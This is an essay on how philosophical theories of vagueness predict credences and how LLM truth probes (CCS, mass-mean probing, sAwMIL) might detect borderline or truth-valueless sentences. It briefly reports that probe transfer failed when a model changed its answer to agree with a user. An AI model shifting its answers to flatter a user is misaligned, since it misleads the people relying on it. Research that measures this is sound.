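Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be 165 cm or 190 cm in height. He would be tall by all eight reasonable cut-offs at 190 cm and by none at 165 cm. On every theory, we are therefore ignorant of whether he is tall, and our credence should be 0.5 in "He is tall" and 0.5 in "He is not tall". The theories differ about the man we know to be 178 cm, who is tall by four of the eight cut-offs.

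### From truth values to credences

Epistemicists think one cut-off is correct. If they have no reason to favour any of the eight, they should give each a probability of 1/8. Four of the cut-offs make the man tall, so their credence that he is tall and their credence that he is not are both 0.5, as for the stranger. Someone with opinions about how people use "tall" might weight the cut-offs unequally, but the two credences would still add up to 1.

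A supervaluationist can treat credence as the probability that a claim is supertrue. We know that "He is tall" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so both it and "He is not tall" get credence 0. A subvaluationist, who counts a claim as true if it is true on at least one sharpening, would give both claims credence 1.

Degree theorists can treat credence as expected degree of truth. They take the degree of truth a claim would have in each possible situation w and average these degrees, giving more weight to the more probable situations:

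credence in A = Σ P(w) × (degree of truth of A in w)

For the stranger this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. For the man of 178 cm there is only one situation to consider, in which "He is tall" is true to degree 0.5, so the result is also 0.5. The negation gets 0.5 in both cases too, so the degree theorist needs a different test to tell the two men apart.

A conjunction provides one. Suppose the reasonable cut-offs for calling coffee hot are the eight whole numbers from 55 to 62 °C. One cup is at 58 °C, which is hot on four of these cut-offs. A second cup is equally likely to be at 20 or 90 °C, regardless of the stranger's height. On every theory, our credence in "The stranger is tall and the second cup is hot" should be 0.25, because only one of the four equally likely combinations of height and temperature makes both parts true.

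For the sentence "The man of 178 cm is tall and the cup at 58 °C is hot", an epistemicist has 64 pairs of cut-offs to consider, and 16 of them make both parts true, which gives a probability of 0.25. The conjunction is not supertrue, so its probability of supertruth is 0. On the minimum rule for "and", it is true to degree 0.5.

| Rule for credence | Stranger: tall / not tall | Man of 178 cm: tall / not tall | Conjunction, both unknown | Conjunction, both borderline |
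|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, equal weight for each cut-off | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of supertruth | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected degree of truth, minimum rule | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The negation test adds the credences in a claim and its negation. It separates ignorance from vagueness on views with truth-value gaps, where the total for the borderline man is 0, and on subvaluationism, where the total is 2. The conjunction test separates them on those views and on the degree view. Neither test separates them if epistemicism is correct, since vagueness would then be a kind of ignorance.

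If a truth probe's scores behave like credences, we can use these numbers to predict them. A probe's construction doesn't guarantee that they do. It scores each sentence separately, so its scores for "He is tall" and "He is not tall" can add up to more or less than 1.

Both claims in the conjunction test have to be borderline, because pairing the claim about the stranger with the one about the cup at 58 °C gives 0.25 even under the minimum rule. A score near 0.25 for two borderline claims would count against the minimum rule, but it wouldn't refute degrees of truth in general, because other rules for "and" can give different values. Łukasiewicz's strong "and", for example, gives 0 for two half-true claims.

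The two claims must also be independent. As Égré and Ripley note, the laws of probability alone only limit a conjunction's probability to a range. If both parts have a probability of 0.5, the conjunction can have any probability from 0 to 0.5. Two men who both measure 178 cm would make a bad test pair because the same cut-off applies to both, so an epistemicist should give "Both men are tall" a credence of 0.5, the same as a degree theorist.

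### Low confidence in a claim and in its negation

Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, defends low credence in both an indeterminate claim and its negation. He starts from the feeling that there is no point in speculating whether Joe is rich once we know Joe's finances and can see that the case is borderline. We don't feel this way about every unanswerable question. Physics may imply that nobody can ever learn certain details about the inside of a black hole, but there is still a fact to wonder about. Field finds it incredible that there is a hidden fact of this sort about whether Joe is rich, and thinks that assigning an ordinary probability to "Joe is rich" would suggest that there is.

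Field's rule uses an ordinary probability function P, purely as a mathematical device, to define a person's credences Q:

Q(A) = P(determinately A)

It follows that

Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 − P(it is borderline whether A)

Suppose a man is equally likely to be 165, 178 or 190 cm tall, and 178 cm is a borderline case of being tall. Then Q("He is tall") and Q("He is not tall") are each 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability that he is borderline. The negation test can therefore measure how far someone regards a claim as indeterminate, as well as whether they do. Q("He is tall or not tall") is 1, because the disjunction is determinately true at all three heights.

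Field's credences are belief functions, a generalisation of probability that Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Where probability theory has an equation for "or", belief functions obey an inequality (along with similar ones for longer disjunctions):

Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B)

Low total confidence in a claim and its negation can also come from caution about an ordinary fact. Someone who knows little about a bent coin may say only that the probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest probabilities they allow are then 0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails, which add up to 0.4 even though the toss will have a determinate result.

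Field replies that such lower bounds don't generally obey the inequality. Let A be "A fair coin lands heads", let C be an unrelated claim whose probability is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and let B be "A and C are both true or both false". The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for "A and B" and 0.6 for "A or B", but the inequality requires at least 0.9 for "A or B". This difference distinguishes the two structures, but only for someone who has measured credences in several related claims. A low total for one sentence and its negation would be consistent with both explanations.

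Sentences with "determinately" provide another check. On Field's account, a person has the same credence in "He is tall" as in "He is determinately tall", but different credences in their negations. If the man is clearly borderline, the person has credence 0 in "He is not tall" and credence 1 in "He is not determinately tall". *Indeterminacy and Triviality* uses betting considerations to support a related principle, which links certainty that Frida is tall to certainty that she is determinately tall. It also argues that this principle, together with minimal further premises, leads to a puzzle.

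It can seem odd to be certain that the man is tall or not tall but have no confidence in either alternative. Field thinks this seems odd partly because we lacked a clear model of such a state of mind. Belief functions now supply one and show that the combination is coherent, but they don't explain why a rational person should adopt it. Field treats the refusal to assign ordinary probabilities as a natural part of how people think that needs no special explanation.

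I think a bigger problem is the way confidence changes with height.

A man of 181 cm is tall on seven of the eight cut-offs and a man of 175 cm on only one, yet on Field's view "He is tall" gets a credence of 0 for both. Most people would be much more willing to call the first man tall. Field can soften this result by appealing to higher-order vagueness. If we are unsure whether 182 cm is an admissible cut-off, we should give some credence to the claim that a man of 181 cm is determinately tall, and that credence would rise gradually with height.

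### Vague partial belief

In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Stephen Schiffer started from the gradual change in confidence across borderline cases and proposed that these cases call for a separate kind of partial belief, with its own rules. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the idea with soldiers who march past in order of decreasing height. Our confidence that the soldier in front of us is tall slowly fades, but we don't think we are missing evidence about a further fact. It also sounds wrong to call the later soldiers less likely to be tall, although we can call them less likely to be over 5 feet 10.

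The most important difference between ordinary uncertainty and confidence in a borderline claim concerns conjunctions. In Schiffer's example, someone plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one at a time, and Wright adds that he gains a little fat with each hair he loses. Eventually he is borderline bald and borderline fat. Suppose we can't weigh him or count his hairs, and have a credence of 0.6 that he weighs over 220 pounds and 0.6 that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If these claims are independent, our credence in their conjunction should be only 0.36, so we should think it is probably false even though each claim is probably true. But someone who hesitantly accepts "Tom is fat" and "Tom is bald" seems free to accept "Tom is fat and bald" with the same hesitation.

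The example is flawed because Tom's weight and baldness increase together, and anyone who knows this shouldn't treat the measurements as independent. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* gives a cleaner example. Before two fair coins are tossed, we should have a credence of 0.25 that the first will land heads and the second tails. But if the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe the conjunction that the first is shiny and the second is old.

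Wright points out that this would be a serious objection to epistemicism. For an epistemicist, "shiny" and "old" have sharp boundaries that we can't locate, so our confidences should multiply as they do for the coin tosses. Schiffer instead gives an "and" claim the lower of its two parts' confidences and an "or" claim the higher. The philosopher Elia Zardini observes that Schiffer doesn't need confidence in the conjunction to be exactly the minimum, only to fall appreciably less than multiplication would require, so a test should look for a value well above 0.25.

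So far the evidence is mostly philosophers' sense of what would be reasonable. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often overrate conjunctions even when the claims are precise, so an experiment would need precise conjunctions for comparison. Competent speakers may also differ. In *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, Wright imagines Tim, who uses vague words as well as anyone but is a convinced epistemicist, and so multiplies his confidence in the separate claims to get his confidence in their conjunction. He also imagines Hugh, who is completely certain of every verdict he reaches, even in borderline cases. Both fully understand "tall". If Wright is right about them, a speaker's confidence may reflect temperament or philosophical opinions, and it can't settle which theory of vagueness is correct. The same would apply to a language model whose scores fitted one row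 of the table.

MacFarlane finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief, ordinary and vague, compelling but shows that Schiffer's rules for combining them don't work. The minimum rule gives the wrong result for linked claims, such as "The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not". Schiffer also requires that a person's ordinary and vague belief in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. MacFarlane describes someone who is unsure how much hair Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline cases. For "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", the rules give ordinary belief of 0.06 in the conjunction and 0.44 in its negation, and vague belief of 0.26 and 0.21, which add up to 0.97 instead of 1.

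### One number for uncertainty and vagueness

Nicholas J. J. Smith avoids this difficulty by using only one kind of credence, the expected degree of truth. Suppose "Don is tall" is true to degree 0.5 if he measures 178 cm and to degree 1 if he measures 190 cm. If there is an 80% chance of the first height and a 20% chance of the second, our credence that he is tall should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The formula gives ordinary probabilities when nothing is vague, because every degree of truth is then 0 or 1, and it gives the degree of truth when we are certain of the facts. Smith's main reason for wanting a single number is that people act in one way at a time. We can't both back slowly away from a dog and run from it screaming, so our tendency to treat it as dangerous must have a single strength.

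Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's formula does not allow for differences between people. Bob and Cam both know Tek's height, and Tek is borderline tall. Bob uses the word "tall" a little more generously, so he is more inclined to call Tek tall. The formula gives them the same credence because it uses the actual degree of truth. A degree theorist could fix this by using each person's own estimate of that degree and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged.

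Keefe's objections about action are harder to meet. Smith thinks it is irrational to place an ordinary bet on a borderline claim, since nothing would decide who had won, but betting on a fair coin is not irrational. A credence of 0.5 therefore calls for different behaviour depending on where it came from. Someone who wants coffee might accept a sealed cup that is equally likely to contain coffee or tea, but not want a drink halfway between the two. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* similarly argues that two rational people with identical preferences and the same overall credence can make different decisions. If so, a single number leaves out something a rational person needs to know, even if it correctly sums up their confidence.

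### Ordinary probabilities without a hidden cut-off

Keefe notes that supervaluationists can measure the proportion of sharpenings on which a claim is true. They can use this proportion as their credence instead of the probability of supertruth. "He is tall" then gets 0.5, its negation 0.5, and the conjunction about the man and the coffee 0.25. An epistemicist would assign the same numbers but would also believe that one cut-off is correct. Because the proportions obey the laws of probability, they also give the right credences for linked claims.

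The table therefore tests theories of vagueness combined with rules for credence. Credences of 0 in both a claim and its negation would fit supervaluationism with Field's rule, while credences of 0.5 in both would fit supervaluationism with a rule based on proportions.

It is less clear what the proportions are probabilities of. The online essay *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language* treats every vague statement as having a precise intended meaning that the hearer must guess. A commenter replies that someone who says a shop is 500 metres away has no exact range in mind. Even with every relevant measurement, the speaker might be unable to say whether the statement was true, so there may be no fact for the hearer to be uncertain about. Keefe avoids the problem by treating the proportions as a tool that sometimes helps model people's beliefs, and denies that they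 are degrees of truth.

Keefe also doubts that a theory of vagueness should recommend any particular credence. People asked whether a man of borderline height is tall may say that they don't know, that he neither is nor isn't, or that he is "tallish". An exact credence may not represent any of these responses well.

### Does a borderline case involve ignorance?

The credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are easiest to justify if there is something we don't know. Dorr's argument from "He is tall or he is not tall" supports that conclusion, but his *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (2003) rejects the premise, shared by most participants in the debate, that nobody can know whether P when it is indeterminate whether P. David Barnett's *Does Vagueness Exclude Knowledge?* (2011) defends a similar position. It accepts that nobody *clearly* knows whether a borderline man is bald, but denies that it follows that nobody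 knows.

If it is indeterminate whether a fully informed observer knows that the man of 178 cm is tall, it may also be indeterminate how confident the observer should be. The right credence would be 1 on four sharpenings and 0 on the other four. The observer would then have no usable advice, and an experimenter would have no particular number to look for.

*On Being in a Quandary* (Wright, 2001) describes a borderline case as one where we don't know what to say, don't know how to find out, and have no reason to think that anyone could. But we don't know that finding out is impossible either. On this view, it is a mistake to say that there is no fact of the matter, and we also lack grounds for saying that there is one. Wright's later paper supports this by observing that if someone calls a patch between red and orange "red", we don't ordinarily treat them as mistaken, though we should if we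 knew that neither answer was correct.

Wright doesn't attach numbers to a quandary, but his view has consequences for compound claims. We can reject the contradiction "He is tall and not tall". We are not entitled to assert "He is tall or not tall", because we lack grounds for applying the law of excluded middle to borderline cases. A person in a quandary should therefore be less than certain of the disjunction. Field, epistemicists and supervaluationists all recommend certainty in it, so views that agree about the simple claim can disagree about the disjunction. The minimum and maximum rules also differ from Wright's view, because they give 0.5 for both the disjunction and the contradiction.

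Greenough (2009), in *On what it is to be in a quandary*, raises several problems for Wright's account and proposes a simpler version that drops the claim that, for all we know, a verdict on a borderline case could be knowledge.

### False presuppositions and ambiguous wording

Someone can have low confidence in both a sentence and its apparent negation even when neither is vague. On Strawson's approach, someone who knows that France has no king should assign probability 0 to both "The present king of France is bald" and "The present king of France is not bald" being true. On Russell's analysis, the second sentence gets 0 if it means that France has a king who isn't bald, and 1 if it negates the whole first sentence.

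A classical logician can therefore give 0 to both sentences on the first reading without accepting a truth-value gap, because on that reading neither sentence negates the other. "It is not the case that the present king of France is bald" is a better test sentence, since it favours the reading on which Russell and Strawson disagree.

When a sentence is ambiguous, the right credence depends on which question we ask. Suppose a friend says that *The Office* ended in 2013, and we think they are equally likely to mean the British or the American series. Our credence that they said something true should be 0.5, because they had one series in mind and we don't know which. If we ask whether the sentence itself is true, before anyone has chosen a reading, those who think it has no truth value can give 0 to both the sentence and its negation. An experimenter who presents the sentence without a speaker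 or a context hasn't specified which question the credence should answer.

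## What does a true-or-false probe report about a sentence that is neither?

For the man of 178 cm, a supervaluationist may give credence 0 to both "He is tall" and "He is not tall", while an epistemicist gives 0.5 to both. A researcher looking for either pattern in a model needs a probe that could produce it. The usual training methods make such a probe harder to build, because they assume that every sentence is true or false.

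### Training with two labels

Marks and Tegmark introduced mass-mean probing, their difference-of-averages method, because logistic regression can miss the direction that represents truth. If the direction for another feature of the sentences isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to reduce the interference. Both methods require every training sentence to be labeled true or false, so a researcher can include a borderline sentence only by giving it one of those labels.

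A trained probe will score a borderline sentence, but its training labels don't determine what the score should be. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give "France is hexagonal" as an example of a hard-to-label sentence. They also list properties a probe could pick up instead of truth, including "true and verifiable" and "true or ambiguous". A probe for "true and verifiable" should score "France is hexagonal" low, and a probe for "true or ambiguous" might well score it high. The two probes would be equally accurate on plainly true and plainly false sentences.

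### Contrast-consistent search

Mass-mean probing and logistic regression score a sentence and its negation separately. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, instead built the relation between the two into the training. They wanted a probe that needs no labels, because people may be unable to check some of what a model knows. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

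1. Write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with the answer "No" (x−).
2. Record the model's activation for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which answer it was given.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, choosing the probe that minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

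[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The squared difference is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every sentence. The confidence loss, the square of the smaller number, prevents this by penalising that number unless it is 0.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Swapping every "yes" and "no" leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set.

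Both parts of the loss make sense for "Are cats mammals?". The table shows what they do with other pairs of outputs.

| p(x+), p(x−) | Possible interpretation | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Certainly yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Probably yes | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Ignorance, or a half-true claim | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | The equal pair with the lowest loss | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
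| 0, 0 | Neither claim is supertrue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Both claims are true (subvaluationism) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both outputs equal p, the loss is (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. Moving the outputs apart reduces the loss further, to 0.16 at (0.6, 0.4) and to 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is therefore lowest when the probe gives a definite verdict on whether the man is tall, regardless of which verdict it gives.

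Burns and colleagues say that the confidence loss can be seen as imposing the law of excluded middle, by which they mean that every statement is true or false. Philosophers usually call that principle bivalence, and supervaluationists reject it while keeping excluded middle. The confidence loss alone doesn't impose bivalence, because it is zero for the supervaluationist's pair, (0, 0), which only the consistency loss penalizes.

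This calculation has limits as a prediction. The loss applies only during training, so if all the training questions are clear, it never penalizes the probe's scores on borderline pairs. If some training questions are borderline, the probe still uses a single direction for every pair, and that direction may fail to separate the borderline ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also suggests that the loss may matter less than it seems to. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% with a simpler method that doesn't use the loss. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most.

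Burns and colleagues restrict CCS to questions with a "well-defined answer" and leave less clear-cut questions to future work. They add that, technically, the method needs only two mutually exclusive answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. That condition seems too weak, because a lukewarm review may be neither, and the consistency loss assumes that one of the two answers is right.

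### Three reasons for a score near 0.5

After training, CCS combines its two outputs into a single probability of "yes":

½ [p(x+) + 1 − p(x−)]

The combined score is 0.5 when the two outputs are (0.5, 0.5), but also when they are (0, 0) or (1, 1), so it hides the differences that the negation test needs. Researchers could easily avoid this by reporting both outputs.

Even then, the outputs would not be the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a CCS probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of how confident the model is. The loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0001. So a CCS probe may give a confident score both when the model is ignorant and when the question is indeterminate.

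Logistic regression doesn't have this defect, because its training penalises confident errors, but its scores can still differ from the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes.

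A middling score can reflect ignorance, indeterminacy or a weak probe. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on improving CCS, notes that CCS results vary widely between runs, datasets and models, and that finding a good probe may take many attempts. Supervised probes can be weak too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on equations such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", which are all determinately true or false. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each equation was correct and probed its activations, the AUROC was only 0.59, even on equations of the same kind as those used in training.

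*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) addresses part of this problem with a probe that keeps a range of classifiers that fit the training data. If they all give a sentence 0.5, the label is fuzzy. If some give it nearly 1 and others nearly 0, the probe needs more examples. This helps identify a weak probe, but it detects gaps in the probe's training data, not the model's. A claim about a village post office that the model never read about and a claim that a man of borderline height is tall could both still count as fuzzy.

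Other methods of measuring a model's uncertainty have similar trouble. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested a range of them on a dataset that labels each question with the source of its uncertainty. Many worked well when the model only lacked knowledge, but became less accurate or misleading when the uncertainty had other sources, such as ambiguous wording. Researchers also can't find indeterminate sentences just by looking for middling scores, because two-way probes often classify such sentences as true or false with high confidence.

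### Adding an "uncertain" class

In 2023, *Does It Know?* extended CCS to sort sentences into true, false and uncertain, again without labels. Excluding the sentences classed as uncertain made the remaining verdicts more accurate across several models and tasks.

The extension is meant to capture "uncertainty or ambiguity", and it puts both in the same class. The accuracy gain doesn't show which of them the probe detected, because removing either kind of sentence could raise accuracy. The test set built for the method contains only statements that are true or false, taken from news articles and in some cases falsified. The statements are dated, so researchers can select events from after a model's training ended, which the model has had no chance to learn about. That is a good test for ignorance, but a probe could pass it without responding to ambiguous or vague sentences.

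### Negation

The negation test works only if the probe handles "not" correctly, and early probes often didn't. Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from LLaMA-30B to rebuild a set of probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. After training on other topics, the probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they got only 37–41% right, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

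A probe that is insensitive to "not" could falsely appear to support almost any theory. If it gives 0.1 to both "He is tall" and "He is not tall", it seems to support a truth-value gap, and if it gives 0.9 to both, it seems to support subvaluationism. Researchers should therefore check that the two scores add up to about 1 for clear cases before interpreting their sum for a borderline case.

CCS failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on simple sentences and their negations, and it reached losses of 0.013 or less with an accuracy of only 50–57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, with average scores of at least 0.97 for sentences without "not" and at most 0.04 for sentences with it. Such a probe would probably score "He is tall" near 1 and "He is not tall" near 0 for a man of any height. These scores would pass the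 check that they add up to 1, so their accuracy has to be checked separately.

Later work suggests that training the probes better can largely solve these problems. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both statements about cities and their negations transferred better to other negated statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated sentences, which separated true from false as well as before. They conclude that the earlier failure lay in the probes and not in the model's representations.

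A probe's results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal's *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* proposes measures for CCS of whether a model's representations stay consistent when a statement is reversed.

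### Unfamiliar wording, prompts and tasks

Even a probe that handles negation may fail on unusual sentences. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, translating them or changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained and tested more than 2,000 probes on ten models and four datasets. On simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC generally fell as the model assigned the wording a lower probability, even though the probes had been trained on the altered sentences. The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, and very slight for Gemma-3-4B. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC more than its effect on probability would suggest.

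Sentences about winged leopards or borderline heaps are also unusual. If a probe separates them poorly from true and false sentences, the cause may be their odd wording rather than their lack of a truth value. A fair comparison needs plainly true and plainly false sentences whose wording is equally improbable.

A probe's results also depend on the prompt and the task. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two prompts were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, so a probe fitted to one kind of prompt may not work with the other. Task difficulty also had a large effect. A probe trained to judge how many of two listed cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. They tested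 only models with two to nine billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others. Transfer failed (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so poor transfer doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. The training data may just have been too narrow to pick it out.

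These results may not hold for indeterminate sentences, because Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous examples from their data. They also count some fictional statements as true, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", although Frodo never existed. A high score for a sentence about someone who doesn't exist may therefore mean that the model treats the sentence as part of a story.

A probe can score the same sentence differently in different contexts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested how much the scores for a claim depend on a premise placed before it, and found that truth directions are sensitive to context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores through conversations with Gemma-3-27B. In one, a model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. The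 scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed, so the probe now classified as true the answer it had classified as false.

The scores also reversed in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, which Lampinen and colleagues added because the correct answers there should be less ambiguous than those about machine consciousness. The reversal therefore doesn't seem to depend on a question having no agreed answer. This complicates any test of MacFarlane's view that speakers settle what counts as "large" as they talk. If a probe's score for "The 84 mm apple is large" rises after both speakers accept the claim, that fits his view, but the score for a plainly false claim might also rise once both speakers accept it.

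## Does a third "neither" class detect missing truth values or unfamiliar names?

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, instead of only true and false. It was accurate on nearly all of the 16 models they tested. This doesn't show that the models internally represent the lack of a truth value, because every statement in the third class contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model could process such statements differently just because the names are unfamiliar.

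### Defining "neither" by lack of support

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad start from what a model learned in training, which they call its internal probabilistic knowledge, K. They define the three classes by how much K supports a statement φ and its negation:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- φ is false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds

The thresholds ζ and ξ can be any numbers above 0 and up to 1. If both are 0.8 and a model gives 0.95 to "Riga is in Latvia", the statement counts as true. If the model gives 0.5 to "The village post office opened before 1900" and 0.5 to its negation, the statement counts as neither, although it is either true or false.

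Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put a statement in the third class when the model lacks support for it. This defines ignorance rather than a truth-value gap, even though they describe their method as three-valued logic and mention contested and underspecified claims among the statements that need a third class.

"He is tall", said of the 178 cm man, would probably fall into the "neither" class too. An epistemicist would have a credence of 0.5 in both the sentence and its negation, and Field recommends a credence of 0 in both. All of these are below 0.8, so even a perfect measurement of this class would mix ignorance with indeterminacy.

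### Reading every token

Most truth probes read the activation at the end of the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that nobody knows in advance which token carries the truth signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false until "Latvia", and the activation at the full stop may not retain the signal. They therefore use multiple-instance learning, which trains a classifier on labelled groups of examples instead of individually labelled examples. Each group, or "bag", holds the activations of all the tokens in one statement. A bag is positive if at least one of its members is positive, and negative otherwise.

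Their probe is called sAwMIL, for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. It uses support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that look for the dividing line with the widest margin between two groups. Training a probe to detect true statements takes three steps:

1. Fit an SVM to the bags. Every token of a false or "neither" statement should fall on the negative side. For a true statement, only the average over its tokens has to meet a target, and the target allows for most tokens being negative. With ten tokens, one positive and nine negative, it is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.
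2. Score every token in the true statements. Relabel a token as positive if its score is in the top fraction η and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Relabel the rest as negative.
3. Train an ordinary SVM on the individual tokens with these new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train a second probe to separate false statements from the other two classes, and a third to separate "neither" statements from true and false ones. They then rescale the three scores and combine them:

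p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(true)) + exp(z(false)) + exp(z(neither))]

Here z(k) is the rescaled score for class k. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a statement can have low probabilities of being true and of being false.

### Conformal prediction

A distance from a dividing line is not a probability. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore add conformal prediction, which turns scores into a set of possible labels with a guaranteed error rate. They set aside about a fifth of the statements and measure how badly each one fits its correct label y:

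misfit = ½ [1 − (p(y) − the highest p among the other labels)]

Suppose the probe gives a new statement 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfit is 0.25 for "true", 0.75 for "false" and 0.8 for "neither". The method keeps a label if more than about 10% of the set-aside statements have at least as large a misfit for their correct labels. If 30% of them have a misfit of 0.25 or more, but only 5% have a misfit of 0.75 or more, the method keeps only "true". When no label or several labels remain, the probe abstains, which is a separate outcome from the verdict "neither".

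The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average if new statements come from the same source as the set-aside ones. None of the set-aside statements is about a borderline case, so the guarantee does not extend to "He is tall".

The "correct label" is also the one the researchers assigned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for treating such labels as a guide to what a model knows, and they want scores that can be read as the model's degree of support. Conformal prediction limits how often the probe misses the researchers' label, whatever the model's state, so it doesn't provide such scores.

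### How well the probe works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets of about 7,000 to 8,500 statements each. One places cities in countries, one matches medicines to conditions, and one gives synonyms and categories for English nouns. About half the statements are negated. The 16 models come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and have about 3 to 15 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards.

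Classification is scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. When sAwMIL had to classify every statement, its average score was 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words. Asking the models to choose between the options worked much less well, and the results varied greatly by model, with scores on cities ranging from 0 to 0.82.

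The next table shows how probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on one dataset performed on the other two. For the two-way difference-of-averages probe, they counted abstentions as "neither".

| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three-class SVM, last token | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
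| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from training the probe on examples of the third class. An ordinary three-class SVM that uses only the last token does almost as well as sAwMIL when neither can abstain. Multiple-instance learning helps when the probe is applied to the whole sentence. In that setting, the ordinary SVM's scores drop to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's scores, excluding abstentions, stay the same.

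Two-way probes classified statements about invented cities differently from model to model. One such probe, based on principal components, labeled 98% of these statements false on Gemma-2-9B but 89% of them true on the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B. By contrast, sAwMIL classified 94–100% of the statements with invented names as "neither" across all models and datasets, and at most 4% of those with real names. So the activations clearly distinguish the two kinds of statement.

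### Steering and geometry

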